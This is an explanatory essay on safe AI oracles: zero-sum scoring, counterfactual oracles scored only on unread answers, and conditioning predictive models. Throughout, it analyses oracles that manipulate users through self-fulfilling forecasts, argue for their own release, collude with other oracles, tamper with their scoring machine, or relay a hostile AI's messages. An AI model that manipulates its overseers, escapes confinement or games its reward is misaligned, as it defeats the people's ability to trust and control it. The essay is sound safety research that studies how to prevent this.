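Suppose two predictors both report 20% for A and 25% for B, and the doctor goes by the highest forecast for each treatment. She gives B, and both predictors score zero. If one of them instead reports the true 50% for A, she gives A. The truthful predictor's expected loss is then 1 bit and the other's is 1.32, so the truthful one gains 0.32 bits. A predictor also loses by exaggerating. If one reports 90% for B, the doctor gives B, and a rival that reported 25% gains about 1.7 bits.

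Hudson proved that if the user relies on the most favourable forecast for each action, then in every equilibrium the user picks the best action and every predictor forecasts it honestly. In an equilibrium, no predictor can do better by changing its own report. With two predictors, a user whose preferences obey a standard consistency condition can average the forecasts instead. The predictors have much less incentive to be honest about actions that nobody takes, though the user can strengthen that incentive by sometimes choosing at random among the actions that seem acceptable. Hudson also proved that any symmetric rule that achieves this honesty must be zero-sum, so developers who want this honesty would have to build it in deliberately.

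The experiments used an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes, in which a randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities. Hudson deliberately trained the models with rewards for influencing the user's choice. Without competition, the models became very accurate about the actions the user took, but their forecasts across all actions improved early on and then got much worse. The user's results soon stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, both kinds of accuracy rose and the user's results kept getting better.

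Zero-sum scoring also reduced steering in models that had already learned to steer. In Hudson's comparison, competition between identical copies worked about as well as removing the training signal that passed through the user's choice. Competition between two slightly different predictions from the same model reduced steering faster and further. The results held under several variations, including another scoring rule and more predictors, but all the tests used the same artificial world.

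### Predictors that work together

The proofs assume that every predictor knows the true probabilities and predicts only to maximize its score. Hudson does not prove what happens if the predictors have different information, though the experiment with slightly different predictions suggests that moderate disagreement does no harm.

Colluding to raise their scores would do little to help the predictors, because the scores add up to zero and no agreement among all of them can raise the total. Hudson even uses coordination to extend the proof for averaged forecasts to three or more predictors. If one predictor misleads the user about the best action, the others can correct the forecast together and gain at its expense.

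The protection fails if the predictors also have a goal besides their score. Suppose that goal is for the doctor to give treatment B, so both report 20% for A. Each scores zero, as it would if both were honest. By lying, each gives up only the chance to gain 0.32 bits by exposing the other.

Copies of one model might not have even that incentive. The proof assumes that a predictor can change its report while its rival's stays the same. If a copy accounts for the other copy reasoning exactly as it does, it will expect both reports to be honest or both to be dishonest, and it scores zero either way.

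Two Bayesian predictors with the same prior and data have the same posterior, so a manipulative hypothesis has equal weight in both. If it makes a false prediction about treatment A, both predictors report the same distorted average and get the same score. Zero-sum scoring removes a predictor's reward for steering, but it can't reveal a false prediction that all the predictors share.

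## What does it achieve to score an oracle only when nobody reads its answer?

Hudson's method removes the reward for steering by making predictors compete. Another method needs only one predictor and scores it only on answers that nobody has read. An unread answer can't start a bank run or close a school, so the predictor can't raise its score by influencing people.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, call a system of this kind a counterfactual oracle. They assume the worst case, in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, pursues only its reward, and has at least one possible answer that would lead people to release it from confinement. If release brought the highest possible reward, the oracle would always give that answer. They therefore arrange the rewards so that persuading people earns it nothing.

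### A sealed answer and a random draw

Suppose a finance ministry wants to know how likely a bank is to suffer a run this week. The procedure has five steps.

1. The ministry writes down its question and defines a run precisely enough for a machine to check whether one happened.

2. The oracle's answer goes into a sealed store, where nobody can see it.

3. A random draw decides whether to erase the answer. In the examples below, this happens one time in a hundred.

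4. If the draw selects erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits until the end of the week, checks what happened to the bank and scores the answer.

5. Otherwise, the developers shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then does the ministry read the answer. Whatever the bank's customers do next has no effect on the oracle's reward.

The draw in the third step is the erasure event. It happens after the oracle answers, so the oracle can't give one answer for scoring and another for the ministry.

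### Why the best answer describes the unread world

If F is the quantity in question and a is the oracle's answer, the reward is

R = I × S(F, a)

Here I is 1 if the erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't, and S is a proper scoring rule. For the bank, F is 1 if there is a run and 0 if there isn't. The average reward is then

P(erasure) × the average of S(F, a) when an erasure happens

The answer can't change the first factor, because a random draw decides it. It also can't change what happens to the bank after an erasure, because nobody has read the answer. The oracle can therefore improve its reward only by predicting F accurately in the cases where its answer goes unread. Its best answer is the average value of F in those cases, which is a probability for a yes-or-no question.

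Armstrong and O'Rourke build their scoring rules from any smooth curve h that always bends upwards:

S(F, a) = h(a) + (F − a) × h′(a)

Such a rule rewards honesty because the oracle gets its highest average score by reporting the average of F. If it reports a, its score is the height at F of the tangent to the curve at a, so its average score is the tangent's height at the average of F. The tangent lies below the curve everywhere except at a, so this height is greatest when a equals the average of F. If h(a) = a², the rule is equivalent to squared error.

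Suppose the bank has a 5% chance of a run if the ministry publishes no forecast or one below 20%. A forecast of 20% or higher leads customers to withdraw their money and makes a run 98% likely.

| Answer | Chance of a run if the ministry publishes it | Expected squared error, published | Expected squared error, unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| 98% | 98% | 0.020 | 0.912 |

Both answers are fixed points. An oracle that maximised its score on published answers would announce 98% and bring the bank down. If only unread answers are scored, 98% scores very badly, because the chance of a run stays at 5% when nobody reads the answer. The best-scoring answer is then 5%, even though the ministry will read 99 answers out of a hundred.

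Because the draw is random, an erasure gives no evidence about the bank's health. The probability of a run given an erasure therefore equals its probability under the intervention do(nobody reads the answer).

### The profits of 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on a small neural network that had to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody read the prediction, the first company earned 25, the second 24, and so on down to zero. If investors and customers read it, the company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the prediction. For example, a company that would otherwise have earned 6 earned 7.8 if they read a prediction of 6.

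The network learned only from erased episodes. Its error fell to zero in those episodes but not in the ones where its forecast was read, because it was predicting what each company would earn if nobody read the forecast. By the paper's formula, the actual profit is 30% higher than that forecast when it is read. The only self-confirming forecast for the company in the example is 10.5, and the training did not push the network toward it.

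The result follows from the algebra, so the experiment illustrates it more than tests it. The network had no way to tamper with its score and no hidden hypothesis that could mislead anyone.

### What the ministry has to promise

The accuracy of the answers people read depends on how well they score the answers nobody reads. If doctors ask whether a treatment will work, for example, the oracle has a reason to answer accurately only if they give the treatment when its answer is erased and record the result. They can use one draw for many questions by adding up the scores.

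The method also requires that nobody asks another oracle the same question after an erasure. Suppose the company would earn 6 without a forecast, and whenever the draw erases the first oracle's forecast, an analyst asks a second counterfactual oracle and publishes its answer, unless another draw erases that too. The second oracle is scored only when nobody has read either forecast, so it predicts 6, and publishing this raises the profit to 7.8. When the first oracle is scored, people have now usually read the second oracle's forecast. The first oracle's best answer is therefore about 7.8, not the 6 that the company would earn without forecasts.

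In the discussion of Armstrong's *Oracle paper*, the post that announced the design, a reader asked why the oracle shouldn't also assume that all its future answers would go unread. Armstrong replied that the imagined world would then be very unlikely and very strange. If each answer has a 1% chance of being erased, three erasures in a row happen once in a million times. The people in that world would probably be frustrated and behave oddly, yet their behaviour would determine every answer. He thought it better to make erasures rarer than to let people ask again.

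### A version with no reward

The Bayesian predictor in the earlier examples doesn't pursue a reward. Christiano asked whether a counterfactual oracle could also work without pursuing one, and *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) shows that it can.

In this version, the oracle receives a series of observations and predicts the next one. If the draw erases a prediction, the oracle receives a special message, e, before the next observation arrives. The oracle always answers one question: if the history so far were followed by e, what would come next? This is an ordinary conditional probability. When the setup leaks no information,

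P(next observation | history, e, prediction)

is the same for every prediction, so there is no loop to solve and no choice among fixed points. For the bank, the answer is 5%. Without the assumption of an erasure, the oracle would have to look for a self-confirming prediction, and people would find it hard to tell in advance where that might lie.

Armstrong suggests comparing the oracle's predictions with and without e to see how far a prediction could manipulate the outcome. In the company example, this would mean comparing 6 with 10.5. However, the comparison measures only the effect of the announcement. A false forecast that the river will stay open could be the same in both cases, so the comparison would show no difference.

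The same post extends the idea to a system that acts. Its designers name a route of influence that they want the system to ignore, and the system judges each action as if that route carried whatever its default action would have sent:

value of action a = Σ P(route = b | default action) × E(score | route = b, action a)

Suppose a system can lend money to the bank, and its designers make it ignore the effect of news about the loan. The system then evaluates a loan by the effect of the money itself, as if customers had heard only what they would have heard if there had been no loan.

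### Learning from randomly chosen episodes

*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Dai, 2019) describes the design as a form of supervised learning, in which a system adjusts its answers to match known correct ones, called labels. On this reading, an erasure means that the episode has been chosen for training. The label must come from a process that the oracle's answer can't affect, although people may look at the question to produce it. The oracle also keeps learning while it is in use, so it can adjust when the world changes.

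Christiano had described much the same procedure under the name "counterfactual oversight". In Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, he notes that training data go out of date and may contain accidental patterns that don't hold elsewhere. Labelling a random sample of the questions that people actually ask deals with both problems. If the questions to label are chosen after the learner has answered, and it can't predict the choice, it can't behave noticeably differently on labelled and unlabelled questions. Christiano expects most systems to need less than this, but he values the method because it takes fairly little effort and should still work in extreme cases.

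The guarantee is about averages, though, and a manipulative hypothesis needs only a few exceptions. Suppose it gives a false answer to one question in 10,000, and training uses one episode in a hundred. People would ask a million questions, on average, before the training data included one of the false answers.

### Answers from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, must choose from a list of answers that its designers believe to be safe. In the most extreme version it can say only yes or no, which leaves no room to argue for its release.

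People read these answers, so every answer can earn a score. For example, someone might ask which of several shares will do best over the next week and reward the oracle with

R = (number of shares − rank of the chosen share) / (number of shares − 1)

The oracle earns 1 for naming the best share and 0 for naming the worst. People can also ask it questions that have no obvious correct answer. For example, a funder choosing between research projects could pay for the one the oracle names and another chosen at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out.

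But short answers can still be self-fulfilling. If the oracle tells investors that one share will do best, their purchases may push the price up. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions where giving the answer doesn't change which answer is best. They think the worst questions are those where the oracle can make an unlikely result likely just by naming it.

Several oracles can also combine their short answers. Suppose five-bit messages are safe, but a question has 1,024 possible answers, so specifying one takes ten bits. Two oracles could each supply half. If nobody can check the first half before the second arrives, the two halves might form a dangerous message that leads people to release both oracles. Armstrong and O'Rourke would use several oracles on one problem only if people can score each part before asking for the next.

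Limiting the agents to a short list of answers does little about a manipulative hypothesis, because how much their answer matters depends on the question. The general only has to know whether to send troops to the river, so a false "no" can do damage even if the list contains only "yes" and "no".

### What happens to self-fulfilling lies

Scoring an oracle only on unread answers removes one of the two ways a manipulative hypothesis can gain influence. In the founders example, the pessimistic hypothesis could keep its weight because its forecasts made companies fail. That can't happen when only erased forecasts are scored. Heitzig supposed that a founder who heard no forecast would have a 40% chance of success, so the chance is 40% in every scored episode, whatever the predictor would have announced.

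A hypothesis that gives 40% now beats the pessimistic hypothesis by about 0.45 bits per scored founder. Its advantage doesn't shrink as the forecast settles, and it doesn't need to describe how founders react to forecasts. If it started ten bits behind, it would catch up after about 22 scored founders, or about 2,200 founders in total with one erasure in a hundred.

The design also stops a hypothesis with 1% of the weight from moving the founders' forecast from 0.9 to 0.1. When the question is about what happens if nobody reads the forecast, the better hypothesis gives the same answer whatever is announced, so the forecast moves by at most one percentage point.

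### The lie that nobody scores

The river case is different because the forecast never affected the ice. The honest answer is 0.9 whether or not anyone reads it, and a manipulative hypothesis can still give 0.1. In 99 cases out of 100, the general reads the resulting average and acts on it.

Rare scoring makes this problem worse. The following arithmetic extends the river example and isn't from Armstrong and O'Rourke. The penalty for the lie is about 2.5 bits when it is scored. If only 1% of answers are scored, the average penalty is 0.025 bits.

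| Share of answers erased | Average cost of the lie about the river | Lies for a total loss of 30 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.025 bits | about 1,180 |
| 10% | 0.25 bits | about 118 |
| 50% | 1.27 bits | about 24 |
| 100% | 2.54 bits | about 12 |

Erasing answers more often restores the penalty, but people then go without more of the answers. At 50%, the general has no forecast half the times she asks, and at 100% she never has one. Armstrong's preference for rarer erasures over repeated questions would reduce the penalty further.

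These averages also don't show a worse problem, that a lie reduces the hypothesis's weight only when an erasure keeps the general from hearing it. If there is no erasure, she hears the lie and the hypothesis loses no weight.

Dividing a large decision into weekly ones also becomes a weaker precaution. When the predictor learned from every freeze, a manipulative hypothesis with nine-tenths of the weight kept the troops away for two weeks. Now it would keep them away until two of its false predictions had been scored, which would take 200 weeks on average.

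Learning from the unerased episodes as well does not let the sequence predictor avoid this problem, because the forecast it releases is of what would follow e. A hypothesis can forecast perfectly what happens when people read the answer and make false forecasts only about what happens when they don't. Ordinary episodes never test those false forecasts. A non-manipulative hypothesis about ice gives no reason for the two cases to differ, but agents who control a simulated world can make them differ without lengthening the program.

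Scoring every answer after the event would be the better policy for questions like the one about the river, where an answer can't cause the event it predicts. For the bank question, it would again reward the oracle for causing a run. To choose the better policy for each question, a designer would need to know in advance whether the answer could affect the outcome in this way.

A hypothesis must also match all the data the predictor learned from before release. Erasures don't weaken this requirement, because they affect only what the predictor learns from its own answers after release.

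### A reward for the whole and the agents inside

The reward gives an oracle a reason to predict as accurately as it can what will happen if nobody reads its answer. A manipulative hypothesis distorts that prediction because the agents it describes want influence in the cases where people do read the answer, and they aren't interested in the oracle's reward.

Dai lists this among the problems that counterfactual oracles leave unsolved, and thinks it is wrong or misleading to call the design "both safe and useful" without qualification. His version of the problem resembles Matolcsi's story, except that the people running the simulation interfere with the data used for scoring.

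In the river example, the agents would control what the oracle observes after an erasure and would show it an open river. The oracle includes their hypothesis in its average because, given its evidence, this produces the most accurate answer. The forecast therefore still contains their lie, even though the oracle has followed its incentive perfectly.

Paying a newspaper editor only for accuracy won't change the loyalties of a foreign correspondent who also works for a government. It helps only if the editor can find out which reports are false. The oracle finds out which predictions are false through scoring, which now happens one time in a hundred.

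The same gap appears in a discussion of Armstrong's *Contest* (2019), which offered $1,000 for safe and useful questions to ask an oracle. One entry would train an oracle to imitate a person who can ask it smaller questions while working on a larger one. Someone worried that the oracle might answer the smaller questions in a way that made the larger one easier to predict. After some debate about what the oracle would be trying to do, a participant called this kind of reasoning "a doomed game". The reasoning shows which behaviour would earn the most reward, but designers need to know whether a predictor that behaves this way exists among the candidates and whether training will find it.

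### Keeping the score out of reach

The proof assumes that nothing the oracle does can change its score after an erasure. Alex Turner objected in a comment on Dai's post that the scoring system is a physical machine, and that designers can't make it independent of the oracle's output just by intending it to be. Making the machine very hard to tamper with would still leave the designers running a system that looks for ways to hurt them.

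Dai suggested that the risk would be much smaller if the machine only compared a stored number with a label produced separately. Christiano replied that ordinary training wouldn't encourage tampering. He thought the danger was that training might produce a system with some other goal, the inner optimiser described in the first section.

Dai then described two systems that would be indistinguishable in training, because they behave identically as long as neither tampers with anything. One tries to bring its answer close to the true result, and the other tries to lower the number that the scoring machine records. Dai also realised that even the first system might try to change the result to fit its answer. Designers seem to need a system that behaves as if it couldn't affect the result, even if it could. He called this "a rather unnatural kind of agent" and wondered whether training could produce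 one.

A reader of Armstrong's announcement raised a related objection. An oracle could answer every question with the same dangerous message until someone eventually read it and released the oracle, which would then collect its reward. Armstrong answered that the reward covers only one episode and that each unerased episode ends before anyone reads the answer. The reader asked whether this just assumed that the AI would cooperate. Armstrong thought it didn't, because the designers choose the reward and can train the oracle one episode at a time.

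Whether training limits a system to optimizing within a single episode depends on the method, as Krueger and colleagues found with population-based training. In a comment on Dai's post, Christiano argued that most common methods converge, at least roughly, on doing well within one episode. Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote *Conditioning Predictive Models*, was less confident, because systems that optimize for later episodes might be easier for training to find.

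### Several oracles at once

A counterfactual oracle must learn from outcomes that its own forecasts did not influence. If other people have oracles too, erasing one forecast may leave others for people to read. A commenter on Dai's post pointed out that if separate random draws decide when each oracle's forecast is erased, the oracles would learn from each other's influence and could make the manipulative predictions that the design was meant to prevent.

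The company that would earn 6 shows how this could happen. Suppose two investors each own an oracle, both oracles forecast this company's profit, and the market reacts to whichever forecast is public. When the draw erases the first oracle's forecast, the second's is still public 99 times out of 100. If the second predicts 6, the profit in those cases is 7.8, so the first learns to predict about 7.8. The second then learns from profits that follow a public forecast of 7.8, and raises its own forecast. Under the paper's formula, both settle at about 10.4, close to the self-confirming forecast of 10.5.

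If both investors used the same draw, their forecasts would go unread at the same times, and each oracle would learn to predict 6. This requires everyone with an influential oracle to cooperate, including competitors who may not know about each other.

Oracles that never read one another's answers may still be connected by the kind of reasoning that Rubi and Johannes call acausal. A reader of Armstrong's announcement described an oracle that considers giving an answer which would help to free other oracles. If the others reason similarly, its own choice is evidence that an earlier oracle has already done the same, and so that someone may be about to release it. In symbols, the problem arises if

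P(another oracle gave such an answer | this one does) > P(another oracle gave such an answer)

The reader thought it unclear whether a superintelligent oracle would ignore this connection.

### Messages from the unread world

In one entry to Armstrong's contest, people ask the oracle to predict a message they would write to their past selves. They promise that if the draw erases the oracle's answer, which happens one time in a hundred, they will spend a week observing events and then write the most useful message they can. The message might contain lottery numbers, scientific papers or the locations of disasters.

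The entrant saw a danger that a hostile AI might take control during the week in which nobody has read the oracle's answer, and write the message itself. The oracle would predict that message accurately, and people in the ordinary world would read it as if their future selves had written it. The message might persuade them to build the hostile AI at once. Dai describes a closely related threat, in which an AI or an unfriendly government takes over the data the oracle learns from.

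The hostile AI would have to spend effort in its own world to help a copy of itself in another, where people did read the answer. Decision theorists study such choices in a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging, in which an agent must decide whether to pay money now because a predictor would have rewarded its willingness to pay if a coin had landed the other way. An AI that cared only about the effects of its actions in its own world wouldn't pay. A participant in the contest discussion therefore thought that the danger depended on how the AI makes such choices, and that using these oracles might still be the best option in some circumstances.

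A series of oracles can carry a message much further back in time than one oracle can. Suppose people ask a new question every Monday, and each oracle predicts ten days ahead. Monday's oracle predicts a world in which its own answer went unread. In that world, people usually read the following Monday's answer, which may contain a message from the week after, and so on. A hostile AI that would arise a year from now could get a message to the present through about fifty such steps. This chain can't create a hostile AI unless one would arise at its far end, but it could bring that AI's arrival forward by a year.

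The proposed remedy is for people to stop using oracles after an erasure for the period the erased answer covered, in this case ten days. Monday's oracle then predicts a world in which nobody reads the following Monday's answer, so no chain of answers can form. Erasures are rare, so the pauses cause little disruption, and the operators could buy insurance to compensate their clients for the missing answers. When there is no erasure, people can keep asking as often as they like. The entrant who had warned against all such oracles accepted this as a big improvement.

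A single step remains possible, since a hostile AI might arise within the ten days that the answer covers. Shorter forecasts leave it less time. Another suggestion was that people should have enough power ready after an erasure to stop any hostile AI from emerging before the forecast ends. This would be a lot to organise for a few forecasts, and people would also have to believe that their successors would keep the rule. The entrant expected some people to be tempted by longer or overlapping forecasts, which would give them more power.

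Low-bandwidth oracles face a milder form of the problem. Suppose one of them has to recommend an action, and one option would stop a hostile AI. The oracle might recommend a different option, because the hostile AI would then survive and give it the highest reward.

This danger resembles the manipulative hypothesis but is separate from it. The agents in a manipulative hypothesis may exist only in the calculation, but the hostile AI really would arise if nobody read the answer. Even a predictor with no false hypotheses would therefore pass on the AI's message.

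### Correct about a world that the reader has left

Even a truthful answer about what would happen if nobody read it may be wrong once someone does. The founder's chance, for example, falls from 40% to 31% once she hears the forecast. The oracle correctly predicted what would have happened if she hadn't heard it, but she needs to know what will happen now that she has.

The error can be much larger when the answer leads people to prevent what it describes. Suppose a town asks how many people a flood will injure, and the oracle says 300, assuming nobody is warned to leave. The town evacuates, and three people are injured. The answer was useful as long as everyone understood that it described a town without a warning, but it would have misled someone deciding how many hospital beds to prepare after the evacuation.

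For this reason, Armstrong warns that a counterfactual oracle's answer "might not even mean anything real to us", since it describes a world where nobody reads it. People can often ask about something that depends less on their reaction. A funder who wants to choose a research team could promise that, if the answer is erased, she will pick two teams at random, pay both for a year and compare their work. She then asks the oracle which team would most consistently do better than the others. The quality of a team's research probably depends very little on whether she has read the answer, so the oracle's choice should still be good when she reads it.

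However, she will fund the team that the oracle names, so a manipulative hypothesis can gain influence by giving a false answer to her question. If there are ten teams, a random pair includes the named team one time in five. If one answer in a hundred is erased, she tests one answer in 500. She asks once a year, so she tests an answer once every 500 years on average.

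## What if the predictor is asked only about things its answer cannot affect?

A railway company could avoid self-fulfilling forecasts by asking its predictor only about things the forecasts can't affect. It could ask how much snow will fall on a mountain pass in January, but not how many passengers a new line will attract, because such forecasts influence where people build houses and open shops. The predictor would need no special scoring, and the company could read every answer.

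This limit only prevents self-fulfilling answers. The company still uses the answer about snow to decide how many snowploughs to buy, so a manipulative hypothesis may gain from a false answer. The harm depends on whether anyone can learn the truth, and whether they learn it before they act.

### Sorting the questions

| Kind of question | Example | Can the answer change the truth? | Can it change a decision? | Does anyone learn the truth? |
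|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past fact | Did miners dig under the route of the planned tunnel in the 1850s? | No | Yes | Only if someone drills or finds a record |
| Claim with a checkable proof | Can the signalling program ever send two trains onto the same track? | No | Yes, but people can check it first | Yes, before they act |
| Future beyond human influence | How much snow will fall on the pass in January? | No | Yes | Yes, but after the decision |
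| Future too near to change | Will a train be at the platform in two seconds? | Hardly ever | Hardly ever | Yes, almost at once |
| Future in which nobody reads the answer | How many passengers would the new line carry if the company deleted the forecast? | No | Yes | Not if someone reads the forecast |
| Future after a given announcement | How likely is the line to make a profit if the predictor announces 60%? | No | Yes | Only if the predictor announces 60% |

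A prediction can affect what it predicts even when the date is distant. The company might use a forecast of a valley's population in 2150 to decide whether to build a line there, and the line would affect the population. The date of a comet's return is a safer subject, because readers can do very little to change the comet's path.

Questions about the next two seconds are safe because nobody has time to react, but for the same reason, few people would pay for the answers. Hubinger and colleagues consider a looser limit, the very near future, for a different reason. They want a predictor to forecast research that humans will write, and the less time passes, the less likely a dangerous AI system is to have written it instead. But if people ask for a complete solution to a very hard problem within a few weeks, such a system may be the most likely author.

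One alternative is to divide the research into many short, separate predictions. If each has an independent 1% chance of containing the work of a deceptive AI, it will take about a hundred predictions on average to get one that does.

Even when asked about the past, the predictor might answer as if it could still influence the events, unless it has information that they are already over. Hubinger and colleagues also worry that it might treat its own existence as a fixed fact and, when asked about a different past, describe only histories that lead to its creation.

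### A proof and a tunnel

Suppose the company asks the predictor whether its signalling program can ever send two trains onto the same track, and requires a proof that a small program can check line by line. The signalling program has a flaw that allows this, and the agents in a manipulative hypothesis want a crash. They can make the predictor call the signalling program safe, but no valid proof of that exists, so the checking program will reject any proof the predictor offers.

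If the predictor calls the program unsafe, the company can also require it to supply a sequence of signals that leads to a collision, which engineers can run in a simulator. The agents can still keep the predictor from finding a proof or a collision, but the company is then no worse off than it would be without a predictor. All of this depends on the checker working properly and the company defining a collision correctly.

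Suppose the company asks how likely the planned tunnel is to collapse within fifty years. The forecast doesn't change the strength of the rock, so the question isn't self-referential. But nobody can check the answer before deciding whether to dig.

The honest hypotheses give a 1% chance of collapse, and a manipulative hypothesis with weight w gives 41%. The company receives

0.01 × (1 − w) + 0.41 × w = 0.01 + 0.4w

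If the tunnel is built only when the predicted risk is below 5%, the manipulative hypothesis needs just over a tenth of the weight to stop construction. It then loses no weight for its false answer, because nobody can observe whether the unbuilt tunnel would have stood.

Understating the risk is harder than overstating it. If the true risk is 41% and the manipulative hypothesis gives 1%, it needs more than nine-tenths of the weight to get the tunnel built. A collapse would then count against the hypothesis, but only after people had been using the tunnel.

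Some engineering claims fall between proofs and forecasts in how easily they can be checked. If the predictor reports an old mine shaft forty metres below the route, the company can drill a hole and look. Checking such an answer costs much less than acting on it, so the company can protect itself against false ones.

Hubinger and colleagues doubt that accepting only machine-checkable proofs would be enough, since people don't know how to formally verify most of what they'd want from a powerful AI. They also expect any checking system to have weaknesses, especially if people see the output. A theorem has many valid proofs, and someone might choose one for its effect on a reader. The company could reduce this risk by showing its engineers only the checker's verdict.

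### Supposing that nobody reads the answer

Most questions a railway company cares about involve people who will react to the answer. Several researchers propose adding a supposition to such a question so that its true answer no longer depends on what the predictor reports.

In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues allow questions about a future event "under the assumption that the AI's output has no influence on reality", for example because someone deletes the output immediately. A counterfactual oracle also predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer, but its operators sometimes really do erase the answer, whereas here the deletion can be purely hypothetical. Imagining an unread answer lets people still ask about things that their reactions would affect, an advantage that *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) notes for counterfactual oracles.

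Hubinger and colleagues similarly suggest asking a model to simulate "a counterfactual world in which its predictions are never seen". They have in mind a large language model that predicts what would appear in its data. In their method, called conditioning, people give the model an observation, such as the opening of a news report, and it predicts what would follow. Because people can supply only observations, they can give the model a report that the company ignored a forecast, but they can't make it accept that the report is true.

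Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, suppose instead that the predictor gives a particular answer. During training, they would ask "what would be the probability of event Y if you were to output q" for different values of q, while acknowledging that the predictor might give a different answer. This question does not assume that people ignore the answer. For the new railway line, the company would ask how likely a profit is if the predictor announces 20%, and then ask the same for 40% and 60%.

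Each of these questions has one true answer, the value of the reaction function at q, regardless of what the predictor then announces. Fornasiere and colleagues hope that asking such questions will keep the effects of the predictor's answers out of its training, but they acknowledge that getting accurate answers "remains an open problem".

### Suppositions that are hard to believe

People rarely ignore a powerful predictor. Hubinger and colleagues point out that if a model must assume people ignored it, it may infer an unusual explanation, such as a deceptive AI having already taken over. The model would then predict what that AI wrote, and people would read the prediction.

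They think it would be better for people to commit in advance to ignoring the answer whenever a random number generator produces a certain number. The question then supposes that this number came up, which is unlikely but not strange. The model may still suspect that someone tampered with the generator, however. Suppose the number comes up once in a thousand draws, and the model gives a 1 in 100,000 chance that a hidden AI exists and would make it come up. After supposing that the number came up, the model gives the hidden AI a probability of about

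0.00001 / (0.00001 + 0.001) ≈ 1%

If the number comes up only once in a million draws, the probability is about 91%. These invented figures illustrate a general limit that Hubinger and colleagues describe. Once a supposition is less likely than the existence of a hidden AI that could fake it, the model will tend to predict the hidden AI's output.

A manipulative hypothesis can gain weight in the same way. Under the honest hypotheses, the number might have a one-in-a-thousand chance of coming up, while the agents in the manipulative hypothesis make sure that it does. If the predictor treats the supposition that the number comes up as evidence, the manipulative hypothesis gains about ten bits of weight relative to the honest ones before it has answered any question.

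This doesn't happen if the predictor treats the supposition as an intervention. Under do(nobody reads the answer), the predictor changes that one fact in its model of the world and keeps the weights of its hypotheses the same. To do this it needs a causal model, which Fornasiere and colleagues also consider necessary to make sense of their questions.

Impossible suppositions are a problem too. The probability of Y given X is

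P(X and Y) / P(X)

If the premise X contradicts what the predictor knows, the conditional probability is zero divided by zero, so any answer satisfies the training objective. Bengio and colleagues warn that a hidden agent could use this freedom to influence people. They propose rejecting questions whose premises are too unlikely and having a second copy of the predictor judge whether releasing an answer might do harm. But if the first copy's posterior contains a manipulative hypothesis, so does the second's, and the hidden agent could also lie about the harm.

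Even a perfectly random draw wouldn't remove the influence of other predictors. Suppose a rival railway's model forecasts what the first company's predictor would have announced, and people read that forecast. The first predictor's answer can then affect what people do even though nobody has read it. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the supposition probably has to exclude every powerful AI system. They are generally pessimistic about supposing only that people ignore the answer.

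One way to exclude such systems is to ask about a time before they existed. People could train a predictor only on old data and ask about the period between the end of that data and when the predictor was built, but they would give up much of the available data and could ask about only a short period. Or they could include recent data and ask the predictor to suppose that the past went differently, for instance that a nuclear war broke out in 2020. Data up to 2022 would show that this didn't happen, so the model might infer that the question is about a work of fiction, or that a deceptive AI had manipulated the past.

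### The wrong world

Heitzig has a simpler objection to supposing that someone deletes the answer. Anyone who asks the question and reads the answer knows the supposition is false, and already knew when asking that it would be. He argues that if the outcome depends on what the reader believes, the answer "describes the wrong world". *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) makes a similar point about traders who act on a forecast.

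A critic on the forum LessWrong makes a similar complaint about the Scientist AI. People want its predictions in order to use them, so a predictor that assumes its words have no effect will be less accurate. The critic thinks it would be even less accurate if it also had to assume that it didn't exist, because its chips, its electricity and the scientists who built it would then have been doing something else, with small effects on the economy and perhaps even the weather.

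But a forecast of what would happen if nobody read it can still help someone who can work out their own effect on the outcome. Suppose the predictor reports that the new line would carry 2 million passengers a year if the company deleted the forecast. The planners know from earlier lines that publishing such a forecast attracts builders and shopkeepers, which increases passenger numbers by about 10%. So they order enough carriages for 2.2 million.

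People want a warning, such as the earlier forecast of flood injuries, to tell them what would happen if nobody read it. The company might ask which bridge is most likely to fail if nobody reads the answer, and then strengthen that bridge. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes the predictions that people want about future risks as "self-negating prophecies".

The correction is much harder when readers react to one another. If builders put up houses near the new line only when they expect other builders to do the same, a published forecast might produce a new town or nothing. The planners then have to predict the announcement's effect themselves, and the predictor can't help them because the supposition has removed that effect from the question.

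Heitzig also directs his objection at Fornasiere and colleagues, treating deletion as the simplest version of their proposal, but the objection doesn't apply to the question they ask. If the predictor announces 60%, the supposition that it announces 60% is true, and its readers are in the world the question described. The answers for different values of q also give the planners the information that the deletion supposition left out. Several announcements may still be self-consistent, and the questions don't determine which one the predictor should make.

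### Answers that nobody can score

An answer to a "what if" question can be checked against an outcome only if the supposition comes true. The passenger forecast assumes that nobody reads it, so once the company has read it, counting the passengers won't show whether it was right. A hypothesis that answered 1 million instead of 2 million therefore loses no weight. A counterfactual oracle's answer can be checked whenever it is erased before anyone reads it, because the supposition is then true.

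The predictor has relevant evidence from before its release, when there were no answers from it for anyone to read. An honest hypothesis that predicts earlier railways well has a fair chance of being right about what would happen to the new line if nobody published a forecast. But a manipulative hypothesis can fit the same data and then give a different answer only when the company asks about this line.

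The company can score a snow forecast against the snowfall it measures in January, because the same amount falls whether or not anyone reads the forecast. For the same reason, the company didn't need to ask what would happen if the forecast were deleted.

Asking about different possible announcements also leaves most of the answers unscored. If the company asks about every whole percentage from 0 to 100, it gets 101 answers, but the predictor then announces only one number, and the outcome tests only the answer about that number. Heitzig leaves open how a predictor should learn the effects of the other announcements, "given that only the report actually made ever gets labelled by an outcome".

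This is how the pessimistic hypothesis in the founder's example could control the forecast with 1% of the weight. Its false prediction of what would happen if the predictor announced 0.9 kept the predictor from announcing 0.9, so nobody ever tested that prediction.

A false warning can escape correction in the same way. If the predictor wrongly names a sound bridge, the engineers strengthen it and it stays up, as a weak bridge would have after the same repairs. The company discovers the mistake only if it inspects the bridge before starting work, or if the bridge it should have repaired falls down.

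## Can a predictor forecast its own influence without choosing among outcomes?

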